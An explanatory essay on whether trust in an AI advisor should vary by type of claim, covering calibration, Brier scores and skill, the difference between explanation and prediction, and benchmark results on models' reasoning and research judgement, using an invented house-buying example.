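# Should trust in an AI advisor depend on the type of claim and how far ahead it looks?

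## What it means to trust an advisor claim by claim

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers a person or institution uses to form beliefs or make decisions. Most answers contain several claims, or statements that can be right or wrong independently. These claims are often of different types, such as reported facts, explanations, forecasts and recommendations. A user can trust all of them equally because they come from the same system, which is global trust, or set a level of trust for each type of claim, which is granular trust.

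Suppose someone who rents a flat asks an AI advisor whether to buy a house now. The following answer and its figures are invented.

1. Mortgage rates rose last year from 5.8% to 6.5%.
2. Higher mortgage rates lower house prices, because they raise the monthly payment on a loan of a given size and so reduce what buyers can bid.
3. There is a 70% chance that local house prices will fall next quarter.
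4. There is an 85% chance that local house prices will be higher in ten years than they are today.
5. You should delay buying.

The renter can check claim 1 today against published rates. Claim 2 is a structural explanation, meaning an account of what causes what, and it implies what would happen to prices if something changed the rate. Claims 3 and 4 are forecasts with different horizons, where a horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning its outcome. Claim 5 is a recommendation that depends much more on claim 3 than on claim 4. It also depends on facts about the renter that are missing from the answer, such as the rent and how long they plan to stay in the area. Only two of the five claims come with a number for how sure the advisor is.

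### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is the user's expectation that a claim is right. Reliance is acting on the claim. Reliability is how often the advisor's claims of a given class turn out right.

Suppose the advisor has forecast a quarterly fall in prices 50 times and was right 30 times. The reliability of these forecasts is 60%. If a user expects 80% of them to come true, the user's trust is 80%, which is 20 percentage points too high. If the user acted on 45 of the 50 forecasts, the rate of reliance was 90%.

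Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use autopilots, process controllers and similar systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Its definition of trust is wider than the one above, since it covers any expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. The review separates trust from reliance because reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own ability. A renter may fully trust the advice to delay buying and still buy because the lease is ending, so an observer who saw only the purchase would wrongly infer distrust.

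People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

How much trust is enough depends on the decision. Suppose the renter expects waiting to save £12,000 if prices fall and to lose £18,000 if they do not. Waiting pays only if the chance of a fall is above 18,000/(12,000 + 18,000), or 60%. At the stated 70%, the renter gains £3,000 on average by waiting (0.7 × 12,000 − 0.3 × 18,000). If forecasts of this type come true only half the time, the renter loses £3,000 on average.

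### Calibration and discrimination

An advisor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 claims made with 70% confidence, 70 should be true. If 55 are true, the advisor is overconfident by 15 points, and if 85 are true, it is underconfident by the same amount. Gopalan and Hu (2025) state the condition formally in their survey of the mathematics, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*: for every value v the predictor uses, the average outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false) over the cases with prediction v equals v.

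Calibration makes decisions simpler. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 0.9, so a person who knows the true chance of rain should carry an umbrella whenever it is at least 10%. A person who has only a calibrated forecast should use the same rule, even if the forecast is far from the best possible. But calibration guarantees little about any single day. One calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%, because each figure is an average over a different set of days. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is also perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help distinguish one day from another.

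A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, weighted by the number of claims. If 60 of 100 claims made at 70% confidence are true, and 270 of 300 made at 90%, the error is (100 × 0.10 + 300 × 0)/400 = 0.025. This average doesn't show where the gaps are. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that an error of 0.05 could come from moderate gaps at every level of confidence, or from a small cluster of wrong answers given with near certainty by an otherwise well-calibrated model. The second pattern is more dangerous to a user.

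Discrimination is how well confidence separates right claims from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. If each right claim is paired with each wrong one, one measure is the share of pairs in which the right claim has the higher confidence. Suppose three right claims have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right claim has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Subtracting 0.3 from all five confidences would leave the score at 0.83 but make the calibration worse.

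Meteorologists have measured these properties for decades, but their terms can mislead. The online guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, uses "reliability" to mean agreement between forecast probability and observed frequency, which this report calls calibration.

### The Brier score and skill

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. Claim 3 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if prices fall next quarter and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not. Claim 4 scores 0.0225 if it comes true and 0.7225 if it does not.

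In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to report something other than what they believed. Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome achieves this. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound more decisive raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

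The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it is only a rough measure of either one alone. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model it tested, with 82.7% of answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103. *ConfidenceBench* describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but a good Brier score can also come from separating right answers from wrong ones well.

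A Brier score also depends on how hard the events are to predict. Skill corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a simple reference, such as the past frequency or a market price:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the reference did better. Brier's example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with a score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. The skill is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 0.55. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1, but the skill is the same on both.) Against a constant forecast of 20%, which scores 0.44, the skill would be 0.57, so a statement of skill has to name its reference.

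The two house-price forecasts show why this matters when comparing classes of claim. Suppose that prices rose over 85% of past ten-year periods, and that the advisor always gives an 85% chance of a rise over ten years. If the future resembles the past, its forecasts are calibrated and score 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Forecasting the past frequency gives the same score, so the advisor's skill is zero. Now suppose that prices fall in half of all quarters, and that the advisor gives either a 70% or a 30% chance of a fall, equally often and with perfect calibration. These forecasts score 0.21, which looks worse, but forecasting the past frequency of 50% scores 0.25, so the skill is 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16. A renter would therefore learn more from the quarterly forecast, even though the ten-year one is safer to believe.

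### One record, two opposite errors

An advisor can be calibrated overall and wrong about every class of claim it makes. Take 200 invented claims, all stated with 80% confidence.

| Class of claim | Number of claims | Stated confidence | Number right | Share right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported facts | 100 | 80% | 95 | 95% | Underconfident by 15 points |
| Quarterly forecasts | 100 | 80% | 65 | 65% | Overconfident by 15 points |
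| All claims | 200 | 80% | 160 | 80% | None |

Global trust uses one function for every claim:

g(p) = the chance that a claim is true, given that the advisor stated it with confidence p

In this example g(0.8) = 0.80. A user with global trust can still adjust the advisor's stated confidence. If the advisor were overconfident on all types of claims, the user could learn to treat its 80% as 70%, but would apply the same discount to a mortgage rate and a price forecast.

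Granular trust uses a function for each class c:

g_c(p) = the chance that a claim is true, given confidence p and class c

For reported facts, g_c(0.8) = 0.95, and for quarterly forecasts, g_c(0.8) = 0.65. The global function is the average of the class functions, weighted by each class's share of the claims made at that confidence. With equal shares, it is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. A global function that is right for one user can be wrong for another with a different mix of questions. If nine in ten of a user's questions call for quarterly forecasts, the share of 80% claims that are true falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, even though the advisor has not changed. If the class functions are all the same, granular trust and global trust are the same.

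Real systems can also be overconfident on one type of claim and underconfident on another, though correcting them doesn't always require a separate function for each type. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. One test gave a person's sex and current age, and asked the models to guess the age at which the person would die and the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. Life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Because the two groups also differ in stated confidence, a single function that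 turned 34% into 10% and 80% into 92% would correct both averages without using the type of claim.

Separate functions are useful if claims made with similar confidence differ in reliability. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked a small open model, Mistral-7B, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. They asked each question several times and measured confidence by how well the answers agreed. Confidence matched accuracy closely across the whole group. When they split the people by nationality, the match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. They therefore recalibrated each group separately, which amounts to using g_c in place of g.

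A medical example shows the same pattern, though the evidence is much weaker. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model answered every question correctly in most conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. In cases of moderate Alzheimer-type disorder where some of the information conflicted, its confidence was still 72.8%, but only four of its nine answers (44.4%) were right. If the nine trials were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 14% to 79%, so the apparent drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

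A broader study suggests that it is common, but far from universal, for a model to be overconfident on some kinds of questions and underconfident on others. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) examined 12 models on four sets of questions, 48 combinations in all. They trained a separate program to group questions with similar calibration errors, then looked for regions where the model was consistently too sure or not sure enough. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. Other combinations showed about the same overconfidence throughout. The study used base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants, so its figures may not apply to the advisors people consult.

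### Trust that follows the system's abilities

People already trust one another selectively. In the 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes trusting a certain schoolteacher to teach the reception class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. In a Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill distinguishes attitudes, which are uniform and may not depend on the evidence, from judgements, which differ from case to case. Trusting an advisor claim by claim is a judgement in this sense.

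Lee and See call trust an attitude, but they too want it to match what a system can do. Their terms for describing that match apply readily to an AI advisor.

- Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. This is a different comparison from the advisor's own calibration. If the advisor states 80% for its quarterly forecasts and 65% of them come true, it is overconfident, but a user who expects 65% has well-calibrated trust.
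- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the reliability of an advisor's claims ranges from 65% to 95% and a user's trust ranges only from 78% to 82%, resolution is poor.
- Functional specificity is the extent to which trust attaches to particular functions and modes of a system. When it is low, a person's trust reflects the capability of the system as a whole.
- Temporal specificity is the extent to which trust follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment or from one situation to another. When it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes.

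Granular trust is a form of functional specificity, with classes of claim in place of an autopilot's modes. A user who trusts the advisor's three-month forecasts more than its ten-year forecasts on the same day shows functional specificity, because they are distinguishing between two things the system does. This is easy to confuse with temporal specificity, which means adjusting trust as the system changes over time. Suppose the developer updates the advisor in March, and afterwards only 55% of its quarterly forecasts come true, down from 70%. A user who lowers their trust in March shows high temporal specificity. A user could do one well and the other poorly.

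Lee and See expect trust to be more likely to match a particular part of a system at a particular time when it is highly specific in both respects. They also note that, in research on trust between people, general trust does not seem to be reliably related to trust in a specific person. A user's overall opinion of an advisor may therefore be a poor guide to how much they trust its individual claims.

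### The argument for granular trust

The proposal is to replace a single level of trust with a reliability signal for each claim, meaning information shown with the claim that tells the reader how likely it is to be right. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Reliability differs between classes of claim.
2. A reader, or a program, can recognise the class of a claim before anyone knows the outcome.
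3. Someone can estimate the reliability of each class from data that it is possible to obtain.
4. People make better decisions when they learn these estimates.

The argument needs all four premises. Without premise 1, the class functions are identical, so they add nothing to the global function. Without premise 2, they differ, but nobody can tell which one applies. Without premise 3, nobody knows their values, and without premise 4, knowing those values doesn't help. The premises may also hold for some classes and fail for others, so the answer may differ between reported facts and ten-year forecasts.

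Premise 1 requires that how often an advisor is right differs between types of claim even when its stated confidence is the same. If an advisor states 95% confidence in its facts and 65% in its forecasts, and is right that often, users can already see the difference from its stated confidence. How much would be gained by dividing claims more finely is a separate question.

Premise 2 rules out classes of claim that can be identified only in hindsight. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts, for each of ten days, an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and on two in the second. The first city's mayor has no good reason to complain that the forecasts were too gloomy about the two sunny days, because nobody could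 have picked those days out beforehand. Similarly, "forecasts more than five years ahead" could be a useful class of claim, but "forecasts that a financial crisis overturned" is not, because nobody can tell which forecasts belong to it when they are made.

The same paper introduced multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection of groups that are identifiable from the data. The groups may overlap, as classes of claim do. Claim 4, for example, is a forecast, a long-range claim and a claim about housing. The useful groups do not always match the existing labels. One of the data sets that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied contained human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and its labels "helpful" and "harmless" did not capture the regions of over- and underconfidence. Premise 2 therefore requires classes that are recognisable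 and related to the errors.

Premise 3 is about evidence. The Joint Working Group's guide describes a trade-off that weather forecasters face. Pooling many forecasts gives steadier statistics, but can hide variation and bias the results towards the most common conditions. Splitting them by season or region reveals the variation if each subset is large enough. For an AI advisor, the number of outcomes available also differs between classes of claim. A tester could check a thousand claims like claim 1 in a few days, but must wait ten years for the outcome of a single claim like claim 4.

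Premise 4 concerns the person who receives the signal, and experiments on users provide direct evidence about it. Even someone who used the number perfectly would gain only when it changed a decision. The renter should wait if the chance of a fall is above 60%. If the renter learns that half of such forecasts come true, they should ignore the stated 70% and buy, which avoids an expected loss of £3,000. If they learn that 65% come true, they should still wait, but their expected gain is £1,500 instead of the £3,000 implied by the advisor's figure.

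## Structural explanations: why being right about causes differs from being right about outcomes

The renter's second claim was that higher mortgage rates lower house prices. Next quarter's figures will show whether the forecast in the third claim is right, but not whether this one is. Prices can fall for reasons unrelated to mortgage rates, and they can rise even when higher rates hold them back. A user deciding how far to trust the second claim might therefore look at the advisor's forecasting record, assuming that an advisor that predicts the housing market well must understand it.

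### Do explanation and prediction have the same form?

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises are general laws and particular conditions, and its conclusion is the event that needs explaining. Put this way, claim 2 becomes:

- Law: if mortgage rates rise and nothing else that affects prices changes, house prices fall.
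- Conditions: mortgage rates rose last year, and nothing else changed.
- Conclusion: house prices fell.

An argument that explains a price move afterward is a prediction if someone makes it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction differ only in timing, and that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. If they were right, testing an advisor's forecasts would also test its explanations.

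The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in 1959 with a medical example. Paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but few of them get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the syphilis, even though the best forecast for any one person with untreated syphilis is that they will not develop paresis. Scriven also cited evolutionary biology, which can explain why a species survived an environmental change that no biologist could have foreseen.

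Hempel answered in 1965 that syphilis is only part of the explanation. A complete one would include whatever separates the few syphilis patients who develop paresis from the rest, and would support a prediction. He was less sure that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. Koplik spots, which appear inside the cheeks before the measles rash, are a good basis for predicting the rash but don't explain it.

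Hempel's defence doesn't help the renter much, because the explanations people get from advisors are nearly always partial. Claim 2 leaves out wages, new building, migration and everything else that moves house prices, so it can be true and still be a poor basis for a forecast.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) and in his 1974 Nobel lecture that people can understand the principles of a system such as a market but can never collect all the facts that determine its state, so they can predict only the kind of pattern that will appear. His lecture used the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all that, but a spectator who knows the rules can still say which kinds of moves to expect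 and which to rule out.

Pattern predictions can fail, so they are testable. Claim 2 implies that a rise in rates should reduce bids more among buyers who borrow heavily than among those who pay cash. The advisor could be right about that and still be unable to predict the sale price of a particular house.

### What makes a structural explanation right

A structural explanation is right if it correctly describes what would happen if someone changed the cause. Philosophers and statisticians call such a change an intervention, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates it from observation. P(fall | rise) is the chance that prices fall in a quarter when we see rates rise, and P(fall | do(rise)) is the chance that they fall if someone makes rates rise.

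The two can point in opposite directions. In an invented example, the economy is strong in half of all quarters and weak in the other half, and the central bank usually raises rates when the economy is strong.

| Economy | Share of quarters in which rates rise | Chance of a price fall if rates rise | Chance of a price fall if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Weak | 20% | 80% | 60% |

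Higher rates add 20 percentage points to the chance of a fall in either kind of economy, so claim 2 is true. But most rate rises come in strong quarters, when prices are less likely to fall. Prices fell in 40% of the quarters in which rates rose (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80%) and in 50% of the others (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60%). An advisor that looked only at rates could conclude that higher rates support house prices, forecast a fall with 40% confidence after a rate rise and 50% otherwise, and be perfectly calibrated.

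A central bank that used this explanation to choose a rate would make a mistake. If it raised rates regardless of the economy, prices would fall in 55% of quarters (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80%). If it never raised them, prices would fall in 35%. The renter can't change mortgage rates, so if rates are the only thing they can observe, the 40% figure is more useful to them than the 55%.

The renter does need the right explanation of the causes if the bank changes how it sets rates. Once it sets them without regard to the economy, prices fall after 55% of rate rises, and the old forecast of 40% is 15 points too low. An advisor with the right explanation could revise its forecast as soon as the bank announced the new policy, while one that relied on the past pattern would have to wait until its forecasts failed. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that relationships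 in past data may not hold after a change of policy.

### Why a false model can predict better than the true one

In the example above, the wrong explanation does no harm to the forecasts. It can even improve them, for a reason that Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, sets out. The expected squared error of a statistical model on a new case has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

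Noise is the variation that would remain even if the model were correct and its parameters exact. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average output when it is fitted to many samples. Estimation variance is how much the output changes from sample to sample. A researcher testing a causal theory wants as little bias as possible. A forecaster wants the lowest total error, and can reduce it by accepting some bias in return for less variance.

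Suppose quarterly house-price growth depends on mortgage rates and the number of new homes, which vary independently. When the number of new homes is one standard deviation above average, growth is 0.5 percentage points lower. Everything else that affects prices is noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, and so a variance of 16. The true model estimates both effects, and the false model leaves out new homes.

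In a quarter when building is one standard deviation from its average, leaving it out of the model adds a squared bias of 0.5² = 0.25. Keeping it in adds estimation variance of about 16/n, where n is the number of quarters in the data. With 20 quarters, that variance is 0.8, so the false model, which leaves building out, predicts better. With 100 quarters, it is 0.16, so the true model predicts better. The two models predict equally well at 64 quarters, or 16 years of data.

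The false model's advantage with 20 quarters is only 0.55 on a total error of more than 16, so a user comparing the two forecasting records would hardly notice a difference. The models' explanations differ much more, because the false one implies that new homes have no effect on prices. That would mislead a council deciding how many homes to permit.

Shmueli lists four situations in which leaving an input out of a model can improve its forecasts: the data are very noisy, the omitted effects are small, the inputs are strongly correlated with one another, or the sample is small or the omitted inputs vary little. Forecasts about economies and societies often meet several of these conditions. The formula describes a two-variable regression, so it doesn't directly give an AI advisor's error. But training that rewards only accurate forecasts would also favour the lowest total error, whether or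 not the causes were right.

Explaining and forecasting can also call for different information. Shmueli describes a study of 461 eBay coin auctions that aimed to explain the final price. The study left out the number of bidders because that number depends on the bidders' own choices, and including it would have distorted the estimates of the other effects. Someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction should use the number of bids so far, and the history of bids and prices up to that point helps even more.

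A model that explains something well may still forecast it badly. Shmueli found papers in ecology, economics and information systems that measured "predictive power" by how well a model fitted the data used to build it, which doesn't test how it does on new cases. She proposes treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions and reporting both for every model. Navigators long relied on the predictions of Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, even though its account of the heavens was wrong. Darwinian evolution is a major scientific advance, but its predictive accuracy is hard to test.

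### Earthquakes and epidemics

In *Forecasts are not enough*, the forecaster Ege Erdil applies this distinction to choosing experts. To forecast the next earthquake above magnitude 8 in Chile, Erdil would count how many occurred in the past 100 years and use that rate. Ten, for instance, would imply about a 9.5% chance of at least one in the next year. In the essay's example, someone who knew in detail how earthquakes happen, but not the dates of past ones, would forecast much worse. A company selling earthquake insurance should therefore prefer the count, while anyone who wanted to make earthquakes less frequent should ask the expert on how they happen.

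The contrast is artificial, since real seismologists know the dates too, but it separates two kinds of knowledge that usually come together. Erdil's explanation is that understanding is local, covering a few parts of a much larger network of causes. Newtonian mechanics predicts the planets well because they form an almost closed system with few large bodies, but it would do badly at predicting what a camera pointed out of a window will record. An economist may know exactly how interest rates affect inflation and still forecast it less accurately than a simple program fitted to past inflation, because inflation also depends on oil supplies, food shortages and whether a particular spending bill passes.

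How someone will use the answer therefore matters. Traders rarely rely on academic models of the economy because, according to Erdil, they have little influence over the prices they bet on. They need to know where a price is going but not why. The exception is how their own trades affect the price, which they study in much greater detail.

Knowing a trend and knowing its cause can lead to the same forecast until someone intervenes. Suppose an epidemic has 1,000 new cases this week, and cases have been growing by 20% a week. One forecaster extends the trend and expects 1,200 next week. Another reasons that each infected person infects 1.2 others within a week and also expects 1,200, so both will get the same score. If the government then cuts contacts by a quarter, each person infects 0.9 others, and the causal explanation implies 900 cases while the trend still implies 1,200.

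The explanation can be right and still give a bad forecast further ahead. If each person infects 1.3 others instead of 1.2, weekly cases after ten weeks are about 13,800 instead of 6,200. This small error more than doubles the result, although the account of how the disease spreads is correct in both cases. People may also read the forecast and stay at home, which would make the forecast wrong but not the explanation.

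Bad forecasts are therefore weak evidence against an explanation, but people who forecast badly can use this to protect their views. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded how experts defended their views after failed forecasts. Some said that the predicted event had almost happened, and others that they had only got the timing wrong. Either defence can be true, but if experts can always use them, no failed forecast can count against their views. Shmueli also notes that explanatory models are harder to contradict than predictive models, which either predict accurately or don't.

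The objection matters more for AI advisors because they can write a fluent causal story for an outcome or its opposite with almost no effort. Erdil's argument shows that a poor forecaster may still understand causes, but it gives the user no way to tell who understands them from who only sounds as if they do. A commenter on the essay proposed asking forecasters more complicated causal questions to see whether they lost their advantage. Erdil welcomed the experiment but doubted that it would settle much, partly because it is too expensive to get a separate forecast for every action a decision-maker might take. Another commenter replied that the number of actions is sometimes small, as when one election decides a great deal.

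### How to score an explanation

The commenter is in effect proposing to derive conditional predictions from an explanation and check them. Before anyone could test claim 2 this way, the advisor would have to make it more definite, for example by saying that a one-point rise in mortgage rates lowers prices by 2% to 4% within a year, compared with what they would have been without the rise. Nobody can observe those prices, so a tester has to estimate them from similar places where rates did not rise. Such places are hard to find because mortgage rates tend to move across a whole country at once.

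A simpler question is whether prices will fall if the central bank raises rates in March. The forecast can be scored only if the bank does raise them, and even then the wrong answer may score better. In the invented table, prices fall after 40% of observed rate rises, so an advisor that says 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while one that gives the causal figure of 55% has a worse score of 0.2625. Conditional forecasts test causal claims only if the condition comes about for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

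Experiments meet that requirement by assigning the cause at random. A tester can ask an advisor to predict an experiment's result before publication, then compare the prediction with the result. But many of the causes that matter to users can't be assigned at random. Central banks don't set interest rates randomly, and nobody can trigger an earthquake to test a theory. An effect may also differ from one place to another. And an experiment can confirm an effect without testing its mechanism. Claim 2 attributes lower prices to higher monthly payments, which reduce what buyers can bid. Even if raising rates did lower prices, the cause might be that employers had stopped hiring.

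Some errors can be found before any outcome is known. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, cite earlier work on whether language models' forecasts are consistent with one another. A model should not, for example, give both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A tester can check explanations for consistency too. Suppose an advisor says that interest rates affect home prices through monthly payments. It should then also say that longer loan terms, which reduce the payments, would tend to raise prices, and that rates would have less effect on the prices of homes that mostly sell for cash. If it denies either, it has contradicted itself. But passing this test doesn't show that an explanation is right, because an advisor that wrongly said higher rates raise prices could also give consistent answers.

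The remaining option is to ask experts to judge the explanation without telling them who or what wrote it. They can assess claims that no experiment will test, but they may prefer explanations that are familiar or well written, and they may all share the same mistaken theory. They may also disagree so much that their verdicts carry little information.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how serious the disagreement is in a related task. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Proposals differ from explanations, but judging one requires a view about what would happen if a team carried it out. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same problem was better 53%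 of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only the scores that researchers gave after discussion and with strong confidence. It was 59% for strongly confident scores given before discussion and 49% for all scores given after it. For proposals on different problems, counting only pairs with scores at least two points apart raised agreement from 64% to 79%. So expert judgement can provide a usable standard, but only where experts are sure and see a large difference. An advisor's hardest explanations are likely to fall outside those cases.

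Judging by the recorded discussions, more effort could remove some of the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Careful reading won't resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new conditions, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

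### What AI systems can do with causes and theories

Theoretical physics is a good place to start because its laws are explicit and its answers can be checked. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, got 49 right. Without web search it got 46, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

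The scores come from one run per problem and count only final answers, so a faulty argument could still have earned credit, although the answers were hard to guess. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. After checking with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions and concluded that Astra's answers were correct. An answer key written by specialists can therefore understate an advisor's reliability. If the expert and the model made the same mistake, it would be much harder to find because their answers would match and nobody would have a reason to recheck them.

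In most of the problems, the solver is given or pointed to a theory and has to work out what follows from it. This is the deductive step in Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme, and AI systems are now extremely good at it. The only problem that none of the five systems solved required the reverse, finding a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Explaining house prices is similar, because it means working back from the prices to what causes them to change. One problem isn't enough to show a general weakness, and this one also involved some play on the question's wording. But the result suggests that testers should score the two directions separately.

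The weaker systems made mistakes that a user could easily miss. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the published formulas without making the changes this required. A user who looked up the formulas would find them in the paper and might conclude the answer was sound. Advice about house prices could fail in the same way if an advisor applied a well-supported finding about one country's mortgage market to a country with different loans.

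*PHYRD* (2026) assesses more than final answers. It has 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions and ask what then holds. The paper points out that a correct number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. The remaining failures include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of a theory, as well as algebra errors.

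AI systems do much worse at judging which research is worth doing, at least when measured against expert opinion. *TASTE* turned its researchers' firmest preferences into 92 pairs of proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its maximum reasoning effort and only 48% at low effort. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 out of 100 runs, so Fable 5's best score was only narrowly above chance, and no other model was clearly better than guessing.

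The scores of 98% on physics and 60% on research proposals aren't directly comparable as measures of calculation and judgement. Guessing gets almost nothing right in *TheoPhysEval* but half the answers right in *TASTE*, where human experts reach only 77%. Fable 5's 60% in *TASTE* is 10 points above guessing, compared with 27 for the experts.

The label in *TASTE* is also a preference, not an outcome, so a model that disagreed with the researchers because it had better judgement would lose points. But some of the disagreement is clearly error. Swapping the order of two proposals, which has no bearing on their quality, changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy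 rose by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* argued that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search.

Results depend on how the models are judged. *TasteVal* (2026) uses actual results instead of preferences to score models on designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, and its best model exceeds the expert baseline. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched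 the broad directions of research but did far worse on specific approaches. This comparison measures how well models anticipate researchers' choices, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against them.

These tests suggest that structural explanations don't all deserve the same level of trust. An advisor may be highly reliable at working out what a stated theory implies, but much less so at deciding which theory applies or which question matters. A user can often tell which of these a question involves before knowing the answer. For example, an advisor can calculate how much a rise in rates from 5.8% to 6.5% reduces the loan available to buyers who can afford £1,500 a month. But to say that rates are the main reason local prices fell, it has to pick one cause out of many.

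None of these scores shows how often an advisor that forecasts an event correctly also explains it correctly. A study could measure this directly by scoring forecasts and explanations of the same events. Forecasting tests already collect much of the data such a study would need. In Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena, models give a probability and a short written rationale for events on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The data set covers 1,367 events resolved by October 2025. The forecast scores use only the probabilities, so a bad rationale doesn't lower a model's score.

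Experts could also judge the model's explanations without seeing the outcomes or the probabilities. Suppose they did this for 200 events, and the model gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance in 140 of them. If the experts accepted the explanation in 84 of those 140 cases and in 36 of the other 60, the acceptance rate would be 60% in both groups, and a correct forecast would be no evidence of a sound explanation. If they accepted 112 of the 140 and 12 of the 60, the rates would be 80% and 20%, and forecast scores, which are easy to collect, could partly replace expert judgements, at least for explanations of the same kind of event.

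## Forecasts: how accuracy depends on what is asked

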